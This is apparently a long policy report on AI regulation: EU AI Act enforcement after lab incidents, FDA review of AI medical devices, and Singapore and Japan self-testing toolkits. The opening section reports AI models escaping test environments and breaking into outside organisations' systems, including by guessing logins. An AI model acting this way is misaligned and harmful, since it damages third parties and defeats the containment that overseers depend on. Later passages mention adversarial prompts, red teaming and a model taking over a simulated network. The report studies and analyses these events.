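The Commission's first big cases concern accidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during the company's own tests and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cyber test, partly by guessing login details. These cases are separate from the incident at AISI.

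The Commission had already sent its first formal requests for information in August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

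On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a more cautious statement from a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organisations.

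OpenAI's disclosure came before the Commission could impose fines, so the company could object to a fine for what happened in July. That objection would be weaker if OpenAI had left the same risks unaddressed after 2 August, and it would not apply to a fine for an incomplete answer to a later request. Separately, Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

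Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, sets out this argument using three of the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is somebody who puts a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this argument, a company that only tests a model internally is not yet a provider and has none of a provider's duties.

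The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The Code of Practice fits this view, since a developer can hardly write a model report before release without first assessing the model. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because once a company releases a model, the Commission could examine how the company tested it beforehand. This would still leave out models that are never released.

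OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident found that a model used only inside the company had the largest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover such models. The preamble offers some support for this view. Under it, the duties should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that helps to build the company's next public product might therefore be covered. However, a court can use a preamble to interpret a law but not to override the law's definitions.

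The Commission could also base its case on models already on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A developer would have good reason to reassess a released model's risks if that model, or one closely resembling it, took part in an attack. Zhang reports that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communication during tests in May and let training continue. If so, the Commission could ask how the company responded to the warning.

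The Act's research exemption for AI systems excludes testing in real-world conditions, which means a planned test outside the laboratory, for which the Act has its own procedure. An agent that breaks into a company by accident doesn't fit this description well, so the fact that the agents acted in the real world is a weak argument against applying the exemption.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear agreement on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act, like a product law, is built around putting things on the market. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish a model or code along with a paper may fall under the Act. A university researcher who uploads a small model could therefore have legal duties that a company avoids while it tests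 a much more dangerous one in private.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest powers were designed for products, and withdrawing a model from sale has no effect if the model isn't for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggests enforcing the safety commitments in the Code and possibly restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. These measures would address the cause of the accidents more directly than a sales ban.

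### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious criticism of the high-risk rules is that companies mostly assess themselves. The hiring company chose its own threshold, graded its own test and had a commercial interest in passing. The defence is that the company also signs a declaration for which authorities can hold it to account, and knows its data better than an outsider. Notified bodies could not easily replace self-assessment because, according to the amending law, governments have been slow to set up the assessment system. Article 43 lets the Commission require notified bodies in the other seven fields later, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether the bodies have enough capacity.

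The defence depends on authorities checking. Checking a random sample of declarations each year, including the data behind them, would give companies a reason to do the work properly even if nobody inspected their products before release. The Act allows such checks but does not set a minimum number.

Companies complain mainly about cost. They argue that the Act slows innovation and diverts money from engineers to lawyers, according to Euronews (2026). The hiring example shows that compliance can be expensive even without lawyers. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to grade an application, grading 1,500 takes 250 hours, and the company has to grade more than 1,500 to find that many qualified people with a career break. But a careful developer would do most of this work anyway to find out whether the tool was fair. Extra paperwork is harder to defend, and the July amendments extend some of the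 Act's concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

Late standards add to the cost because companies have to guess what an authority will accept. Postponing the rules avoids that problem but leaves job applicants without the protection for another 16 months. A complainant has raised questions with the European Ombudsman about the transparency of the standards process and the range of experts on the committee. The choice of experts matters because the committee will in effect decide how much evidence of representativeness is enough.

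Some developers have not published the required summaries of training content, and the Commission has asked them for more transparency. Soares quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, who calls such requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Other critics object that even a complete summary would give too little detail. The counterargument is that developers have trade secrets to protect, and that the summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright owners use their legal rights.

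The Office can get much more information than the public sees. Technical documentation has to cover how the developer obtained and selected its data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. The Office could compare this with the public summary and ask for records of particular sources if the two did not match. It could get those records only if the developer had kept them.

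## American premarket review of AI medical devices

The EU's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long reviewed AI medical devices before sale. It authorised the first device on its AI list in 1995 and had authorised more than 1,600 by September 2026. Hospitals have used many of them for years, so researchers can compare the evidence that companies published when a device went on sale with what went wrong later.

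### Three routes to market

How much a company has to prove depends on how risky its device is and whether a similar one is already on sale. The counts below are from IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that tallied the FDA's list on 5 September 2026.

| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices similar to one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device | 1,553 (96.2%) |
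| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, without relying on an earlier device | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | Usually devices that could cause serious injury or illness | Safety and effectiveness, under the strictest requirements | 21 (1.3%) |

To get 510(k) clearance, a company compares its device with a predicate, an earlier device legally on the market. The company may have to test the software, but it does not have to try the device on patients before clearance. A device that enters the market through the De Novo route can become a predicate for later devices. Premarket approval, which can shield a company from some lawsuits, is rare for AI devices.

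The 510(k) route saves companies from running a new trial for every small improvement. A scanner that produces the same images slightly faster hardly needs one. But *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that small differences can add up. Suppose reviewers accept a device that finds one percentage point fewer tumours than its predicate. If they then accept four more companies' devices, each one point worse than the device before it, the newest finds five points fewer than the original, although no single comparison showed a large drop.

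The predicate may also be a poor basis for comparison. About a third of the AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route descend from devices that contained no AI. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, note that FDA rules allow a company to use a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate. They also found that all six implanted AI devices on the list in August 2024 had been cleared through this route. Companies later recalled two of them.

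### What the FDA asks about data

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what a company should submit when its device contains AI. The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA still labelled the document a draft in July 2026. The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of guidance it will publish if it has the resources. AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Companies still have reason to follow the draft, because it describes what reviewers want to see. They can also ask the FDA for feedback before they apply, as the law firm King & Spalding explains.

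According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, companies should describe where their training and test data came from, how they labelled and stored the data, and how they kept the two sets independent. If three of a patient's four scans are in the training data, the model may get the fourth right partly because it has learned that patient's anatomy. Putting all of a patient's scans in the same set prevents this. Testing at hospitals that supplied no training data is better still, because a model can also learn the quirks of one hospital's scanner.

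The reference standard is the answer treated as correct when the company scores the device. For a scan that might show cancer, this could be a biopsy result or the agreed opinion of several radiologists. A biopsy is usually more reliable, but doctors rarely order one unless they suspect something. A test set of only biopsied patients would therefore leave out the cancers that nobody suspected, which may be the hardest to find.

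The data should also represent the device's intended patients, and the company should show how well the device works for different groups and at different sites. Windecker and colleagues warn that a model can become less accurate even at the hospital that supplied its data, because the patients change or the hospital buys new equipment. When a doctor will use the device, the company may need to test the doctor and the device together, an approach similar to AISI's uplift studies.

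The draft calls for more information about different groups of people than China's standard does, but it sets no general minimum for performance. More errors are acceptable in a tool that sorts urgent scans to the top of a queue than in one that decides who gets a biopsy, so reviewers have to judge each device according to its purpose.

### Approving changes in advance

A company that significantly changes an authorised device may have to apply again, which discourages it from improving its model. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve some future changes together with the device. Companies can use these plans on all three routes. The agency issued guidance on the plans in December 2024 and the current final version in August 2025, according to Yoo (2025).

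A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a company intends to make to its device, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. For example, the maker of a tool that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) might plan to retrain it every year on new scans. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many cancers as the last on a fixed test set, with the share found falling by no more than two percentage points in any age group. If a version passed, the company could release it without applying again. Using the tool to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan.

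The FDA reviews the method in advance, but the company carries out the later tests. If the company trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best score on the same test set, that score will probably be too high, because some of that version's lead over the others is luck. A careful plan would limit how often the company can use the test set, or require new scans for the final check. Few devices had a plan before the current guidance came out. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 (16.7%).

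### How a good overall score can hide a failure

A company might train its mammogram tool on scans from a country that invites women for screening from the age of 50, then want to sell it in the United States, where many women start at 40. Younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, which can hide a tumour on a mammogram, and the training data would include hardly any scans of women under 50.

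The company tests the tool on scans of 500 confirmed cancers and aims for a sensitivity of at least 90%, meaning that the tool finds at least 90% of the cancers. Only 20 of the 500 cancers are in women under 50.

| Age group | Cancers in the test | Cancers found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and over | 480 | 442 | 92% |
| Under 50 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All women | 500 | 454 | 91% |

The tool passes review, and an American city where a fifth of cancers are in women under 50 then uses it. There it misses about 143 of every 1,000 cancers, instead of the 92 expected from its overall score. About 80 of those 143 are in the younger women.

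The tool missed 46 cancers in the test, so it could have missed all 20 of the younger women's cancers and still scored 91% overall. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the lowest sensitivity a tool could have for a group. If the tool's overall sensitivity is *S* and the group makes up a share *x* of the cases, the lowest possible sensitivity is 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*, or zero if the result is negative. They applied the formula to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% in published studies, where women were 47% of the patients, and calculated that its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. This is a mathematical limit, and the researchers did not find that the product performs this badly.

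Splitting the results by age reveals the problem with the mammogram tool but doesn't measure it precisely. The tool found 12 of 20 cancers in women under 50, so its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points, the company would need about 139 cancers in the group. If screening finds three cancers in every 1,000 of these women, the company would have to screen about 46,000 of them. Companies can avoid screening so many women by selecting known cancers from old hospital records, which is much cheaper but less like ordinary screening.

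The company could retrain the tool on younger women's scans and test it again, or ask the FDA to authorise it only for women aged 50 and over. The second option is quick and honest, but it relies on clinics reading the label, and a doctor may use an authorised device for other patients.

### What the public can learn about the patients

A hospital considering this tool could discover the problem only if the company published its results by age. Windecker and colleagues examined the public information on 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. It included a clinical study for 505 of them (55.9%). Only 117 of those studies gave information on age groups, which is about one in eight of the 903 devices. Separate information on men and women was available for 145 devices, or about one in six.

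Lin and colleagues read the summaries of 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found that 660 (95.5%) did not describe the patients' demographic characteristics. Of the summaries for devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% gave the patients' sex and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. Reporting seems to have improved, but the two studies counted differently, so it's hard to tell by how much.

Even a full description of the patients would not show how well a device works for each group. Walston and colleagues searched for published tests of commercial AI products for radiology, the specialty with by far the most AI devices. Of the 545 studies they found, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 also gave the product's performance for those groups. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group than older ones.

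The FDA cautions on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the public summaries leave out most of the information reviewers may receive in an application. A figure missing from a summary therefore doesn't prove that the company skipped a test or that a reviewer failed to ask for it. But without such figures, a hospital cannot check whether its own patients resemble those in the test, and researchers cannot judge how strict the reviewers were.

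There is also little public evidence on whether the devices make patients healthier. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked at every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that mainly measured outcomes such as survival or serious illness. It relied on links to trials on the FDA's summary pages, so it may have missed some. A tool that measures the size of a heart chamber may not need a survival trial, but a cancer detector has a stronger need for one because some of the extra tumours it finds might never have harmed anybody.

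Abulibdeh and colleagues blame financial incentives. Investors reward a young company for getting clearance, and insurers often pay for a cleared device even if it has not been shown to help patients. A company that spends two years on a trial may therefore gain little over a competitor that does not.

### Recalls after authorisation

Recalls are a rough test of whether premarket review lets faulty devices through. A medical device recall can mean that the company corrects the device where it is, for instance with a software update, rather than removing it from hospitals.

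*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some many times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

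The researchers then compared devices whose FDA summaries reported a test on patients or patient data with devices whose summaries did not. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without a reported test, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. If 3% of devices with a reported test were recalled, about 8% of those without one would be. The analysis adjusted for the manufacturer's type, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020.

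A follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), examined the 903 devices authorised by August 2024 and at first found a similar gap. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for more than 30 other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the ranges around both estimates were wide and overlapped heavily. For devices whose summaries did not mention whether there had been a study, the recall rate over time was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

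Hardware probably explains part of the original gap. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with a machine, such as a scanner, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Some of the recalls that Lin and colleagues list were for faults unrelated to AI, such as a low battery, a cracked probe handle and grease that left marks on brain scans. A clinical study of the AI would not have prevented these. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may overstate the value of clinical testing.

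Ren and colleagues may have understated the link between poor testing and recalls. Their model adjusted for problems reported after sale. If poor testing leads to more such problems, and those problems lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing. The two studies also used nearly the same devices, so they do not confirm each other independently.

Company size also complicates the comparison. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Alternatively, large companies may have more recalls because they sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

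Recalls are also a poor way to find the kind of failure in the mammogram example. A radiologist whose tool misses a tumour in a 43-year-old woman would need results from many patients to notice a pattern, so a device that is biased from its first day on sale might never be recalled. Companies cannot legally sell these devices without going through the FDA's process, so there is no comparable group of unreviewed devices that would show how many failures the reviewers prevented.

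Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require tests on new patients before clearance, or grant clearances that expire unless the company supplies further evidence. An expiring clearance would let patients use a promising device sooner and give the company a reason to finish its study. But the FDA would have to be willing to withdraw a device that hospitals had come to depend on.

### Devices built on general-purpose models

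All of this review depends on the device's intended use. The FDA uses it to decide which patients the data should include and which errors matter. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. People can ask the same chatbot to explain a blood test, write a poem or repair a website, so no sample of patients can represent all its users.

Whether a product needs the FDA's authorisation therefore depends heavily on what the company claims about it. A company needs authorisation to sell a chatbot for diagnosing skin cancer, but it may not need any to sell the same model as a general assistant, even if thousands of people show it photographs of their moles.

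The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes assessing a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A tool that explains a diagnosis to a patient in plain language would score low on independence, while one that orders a drug without asking a doctor would score high. The Chamber supports the approach but does not want the FDA to extend it to software that isn't legally a medical device. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

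Hospitals also build models for their own use. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, so that these models are neither unregulated nor treated as commercial devices. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that three other experts support the plan.

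The FDA's approach could work outside medicine for systems with a defined purpose. For example, a reviewer could require the developer of a council's housing benefit chatbot to state who will use it, show that the test cases include self-employed claimants, and report its accuracy for them separately. This would be possible even if the developer had built the chatbot on a general-purpose model, since the reviewer would only need to assess its answers about housing benefit.

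### The proposal for an "FDA for AI"

Some people want an agency to review AI systems in general before release. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an FDA-style safety review before companies deploy AI widely. Blaise Metreweli made a version of the same argument in Britain this December, comparing AI with medicines.

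Supporters of an FDA-style law mainly want to shift the burden of proof to developers. At present AISI has to find the dangers itself. Under such a law, the developer would have to produce the evidence and could not release the model until the agency was satisfied. The law can also lead to evidence that companies would not otherwise produce. Drug companies run large trials largely because they can't sell a new drug without them, while most makers of AI devices face no such rule and don't run them. For a model with downloadable weights, only a review before release can prevent the harm.

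Opponents answer that reviewers can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks because it has a specific dose, disease and group of patients, but can't do the same for a model with millions of uses, some of which nobody has thought of yet. Delay also does harm, as defenders found when they lost access to Anthropic's models under the June export directive. Large companies can afford a long review more easily than small ones, and an agency that can refuse a model could abuse that power. Buyers may also take FDA clearance to mean that a device helps patients, when the company only had to show that the device resembled an earlier one.

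Supporters and opponents of an FDA for AI often don't say which FDA review process they mean. An AI agency that copied the 510(k) route might let a developer seek clearance by arguing that its new model closely resembled the last one. That would be a bad way to judge frontier models, because a new model can have abilities that earlier ones lacked. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, was the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. Change control plans would have the same weakness, because they can't cover abilities the developer doesn't expect.

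An agency that copied drug approval would risk reviewing AI models too slowly. Large drug trials often take years, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. By the time the agency finished its review, the model might be obsolete, and users might have moved to a downloadable one that nobody had reviewed.

A narrower proposal avoids some of these difficulties. A central body would test the most capable models for a few severe dangers, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, while agencies like the FDA would review specific uses in their fields. The central body would not need to know every use of a model to decide whether the model could take over a company's network. It would still have to account for attackers, which reviewers of mammogram tools rarely have to do.

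Expiring clearances could also help. An agency might let a developer offer a model for six months and renew the permission only if the developer reported its incidents and passed new tests. This could work for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, but it would do little for one whose weights people can download.

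## Self-testing toolkits from Singapore and Japan

Most AI applications will never reach a reviewer like the FDA or a laboratory like AISI. Singapore and Japan therefore publish tests and guidance that companies can use on their own applications. The company that built or deployed the application runs the tests, pays for them and decides what to do about the results.

### AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched AI Verify in May 2022. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, has promoted the project since 2023. Bird & Bird's *AI testing and governance framework* describes AI Verify as voluntary and divides it into a testing framework, a software toolkit and a report.

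The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks under eleven principles. Four of the checks cover data governance. The rest cover safety (17), transparency (15), security (14), accountability (14), reproducibility (10), robustness (10), human oversight (9), fairness (6), social well-being (6) and explainability (1).

Each check names an outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence a company should have. In one transparency check, for example, the outcome is that users learn about the system's purpose and limits, the process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The company records whether it has completed the process and explains its answer where necessary. This shows that a policy exists, but someone would have to look at what users are told to find out whether the company follows it.

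Software runs the technical tests, which cover fairness, explainability and robustness. The company loads its model and a test dataset into the toolkit, which checks the model's outputs without examining its inner workings. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the toolkit was designed at the time for models that learn from labelled examples, such as one that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". It was not built to test a chatbot's free-form answers. IMDA extended the checklist to generative AI in May 2025.

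The toolkit then combines the test results and checklist answers in a report, with charts of measures such as fairness. AI Verify does not set a pass mark. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* warns that only unmodified reports from the toolkit count as AI Verify reports. This discourages a company from deleting an unfavorable chart, but the company could still repeat the test on easier data and publish only the second report.

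### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

Project Moonshot is the foundation's free software for testing language models and the applications built on them. It can run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and help with red teaming. It resembles AISI's Inspect, but IMDA aims it at businesses and their compliance staff as well as developers.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to test whether an application discloses confidential data. The user connects the application, selects the test, chooses the number of prompts and provides access to a second model that judges the answers. Moonshot then gives a grade from A to E and a downloadable report. The number of prompts matters because a chatbot that leaks data in response to 10% of such prompts has about a 35% chance of leaking nothing in a ten-prompt test.

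IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) explains how to choose tests and interpret scores. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are written to override an application's safeguards. A company first decides which risks matter and what results it would accept. It then tests the whole application, and tests individual parts if the results are poor or the stakes are high. Finally, it examines the failures and decides whether to release the application, repair it or test further.

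IMDA does not set a universal threshold, because a mistake in a poem matters less than one in a diagnosis. A company can compare its application with human performance, a similar product or the previous version. For some failures, such as producing illegal content, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", which means none may occur in the test. The company should set its thresholds before testing, as under the EU's AI Act. It may adjust them afterwards only with evidence and a written explanation.

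IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are manageable but too small to rule out rare faults. An application that passes all 50 prompts could still fail about 6% of the time.

The toolkits are also meant to test for problems that American and European test sets overlook. In late 2024, IMDA and partners from nine Asian countries had experts in language and culture look for bias in language models. They found that cultural bias was common even in everyday use, and that gender bias was the most frequent kind. *Open-source Safety Testing Benchmarks and Tools*, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, notes that Moonshot already includes some Singapore-specific tests. In January 2026, IMDA was still developing others on Singapore's law, general facts and undesirable content.

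### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Between February and May 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation had outside specialists test real applications. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 organisations that deployed or supplied applications and 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. The foundation matched some organisations with testers, while others paired up on their own. The table shows six of the pairings.

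| Organisation | Tester | Application | A main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport Group | Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Chatbot for travellers | Harmful answers and needless refusals |
| Fourtitude | AIDX | Customer service chatbot | Offending religious, cultural or racial sensitivities in Malaysia |
| MIND Interview | Fairly | Screening of job candidates | Different results by sex and race |
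| Standard Chartered | PwC | Drafting emails to wealthy clients | Inaccuracy and breaches of rules on investment advice |
| CheckMate | Advai | Checking suspected scams | Attackers getting fraudulent messages labelled as genuine |
| Tookitaki | Resaro | Summarising money-laundering alerts | Wrong names, dates or amounts |

The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for harmful content. No public test contains the right answers to questions about one bank's internal rules, so 13 of the 17 participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. AIDX dealt with this by using a language model to turn 68 questions from Fourtitude into 680 hostile prompts. Resaro tested Tookitaki's summaries on 400 cases, including 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate errors such as missing values.

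Most testers used a language model as a judge because people could not grade enough answers. This is risky if nobody checks the judge. If an application gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge marks those and half of the wrong answers as correct, the application scores 95% and may pass a threshold it should have failed. Many testers therefore compared the judge's grades with human grades, as AISI does.

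The pilot also showed that testing an ordinary application need not take long. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on it over two to four weeks, though a few spent hundreds. Most used only a few hundred test cases.

However, 16 of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them in a trial version or with a limited group of users. The pilot is therefore better evidence of how to test an application than of whether companies will delay a release after poor test results. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results, so they could not report how many applications had serious faults.

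### Testing a hospital's summariser

Changi General Hospital in Singapore built an application that reads reports of colonoscopies and tissue samples, summarises them, and recommends when the patient should return. If the summary omits a large polyp (a growth in the bowel), the patient may wait too long for the next examination. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe tested the application during the pilot.

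The hospital had been using a standard automated score for summary quality. Such a score can treat every statement as equally important, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps might still get a high score. SoftServe instead checked eight key facts and the recommendation separately. The hospital's experts supplied the correct answers for about 100 anonymised reports.

SoftServe ran four tests:

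- It compared the facts the application had extracted with the experts' answers.
- It compared the application's recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
- It checked that the facts were consistent with one another. For example, a summary that reports no polyps of a certain type can't also give the size of the largest one.
- It wrote the medical guidelines as a computer program and checked whether the application's recommendation followed from the facts it had extracted.

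SoftServe planned a fifth test, to check the experts' own answers for consistency, but did not run it during the pilot.

In some cases the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong, because other facts also led to it. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these errors, which could affect the recommendation for another patient. The exercise took about 30 hours. The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, and the published account gives no threshold.

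IMDA's method can still show how such a hospital might judge its summariser's results, which should be both precise and complete. Precision is the share of the summary's facts that are correct, and completeness is the share of the required facts that the summary gets right. If a summary should contain eight facts and gives seven, six of them correct, its precision is 6/7, or 86%, and its completeness is 6/8, or 75%. The hospital would probably care more about completeness for large polyps than about average precision or completeness.

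Suppose the hospital decides in advance that at least 95% of recommendations must match the experts', and that none may dangerously delay an examination. In a test on 100 reports, 97 recommendations match. Of the other three, two would bring patients back too early, and one would have a patient with a large polyp return in ten years instead of three. The application meets the first requirement but not the second, so the hospital would have to fix and retest it.

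If the repaired version makes no dangerous errors on 100 new reports, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At 5,000 reports a year, that could affect up to about 150 patients. To be reasonably sure the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 reports without a dangerous error. If an expert needs five minutes per report to prepare the correct answers, preparing them all would take 250 hours. The hospital could use a smaller test if doctors checked every summary against the original report, but that would reduce the time the application saves.

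A useful report on this test would identify the version tested and the source of the doctors' reports, give both thresholds and the result for each, and describe each serious failure. It would also specify whether doctors must check the summaries. The test report could support a decision to use the application at this hospital, but another hospital would have to test the application again because its doctors write reports differently.

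### Japan's evaluation guide and data-quality guidebook

Japan established its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. That September it published the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, voluntary guidance for companies that develop or provide systems based on language models. The guide lists ten areas to evaluate: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness and inclusion, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. A companion guide explains how to organise red teaming.

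The guide lists data quality alongside toxic output and robustness, which makes it harder for a company to treat a well-behaved chatbot as proof of sound data. The developer of the council's housing chatbot, for instance, would have to consider the old case files as well as the chatbot's answers. But unlike China's standard, the guide sets no sample size or pass mark for data, so the developer could still miss that the files include too few self-employed claimants.

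The Japanese institute followed the guide in 2025 with open-source software for evaluating AI systems and a guidebook on managing data quality. The guidebook treats data quality as work that lasts as long as the data does. This suits the housing chatbot, because accurate files become misleading when the benefit rules change. As in Singapore, the company carries out the evaluation and acts on the results.

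### How many companies use the toolkits

The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. A company and a tester agree commercial terms, complete the test within three months and publish a case study. By May 2026 the two schemes had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group had 13 pairings, and the pilot's 17 apparently make up the rest. China's regulator completed more than twice that total in filings in an average month that autumn, though filing there was mandatory.

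The software may have many more users, since anyone can download it without telling the foundation. IMDA says the foundation has more than 200 members, including Google and Microsoft, but members don't have to have tested anything. By early 2026, 308 people had bookmarked Moonshot on the software-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Moonshot*. That is a small number for a tool meant for businesses around the world, although bookmarks are a poor measure of use.

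### What self-testing can and cannot replace

Self-testing can cover applications that no government laboratory would have time to examine. The Sandbox has included a chatbot that gives children emotional support and another that answers bank staff in a mixture of Thai and English. A company also knows its rules and customers better than a government tester would, so it can write more relevant questions. A council following IMDA's advice to test with realistic users could include a self-employed courier, and so find the gap in its chatbot's data without inspecting every file.

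But the advice would help only a council that followed it. The company chooses the risks, questions, number of prompts and threshold, and one in a hurry can make an easy choice each time. Companies that volunteer are likely to be more careful than average, so their good results would be weak evidence about the rest. Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data.

These weaknesses matter much more when a company uses the results to reassure customers than when it is looking for faults to repair, because cheating would defeat the purpose of looking for faults. Customers need to know what the company tested and what it left out, and a grade of A does not show either.

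To address the quality of outside testers, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has launched an accreditation programme and approved its first firms. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, it assesses a firm's technical skill, finances and capacity, and accreditation lasts 12 months. Accreditation does not guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe, and it does not cover later changes to them. The buyer of a tested system is still responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

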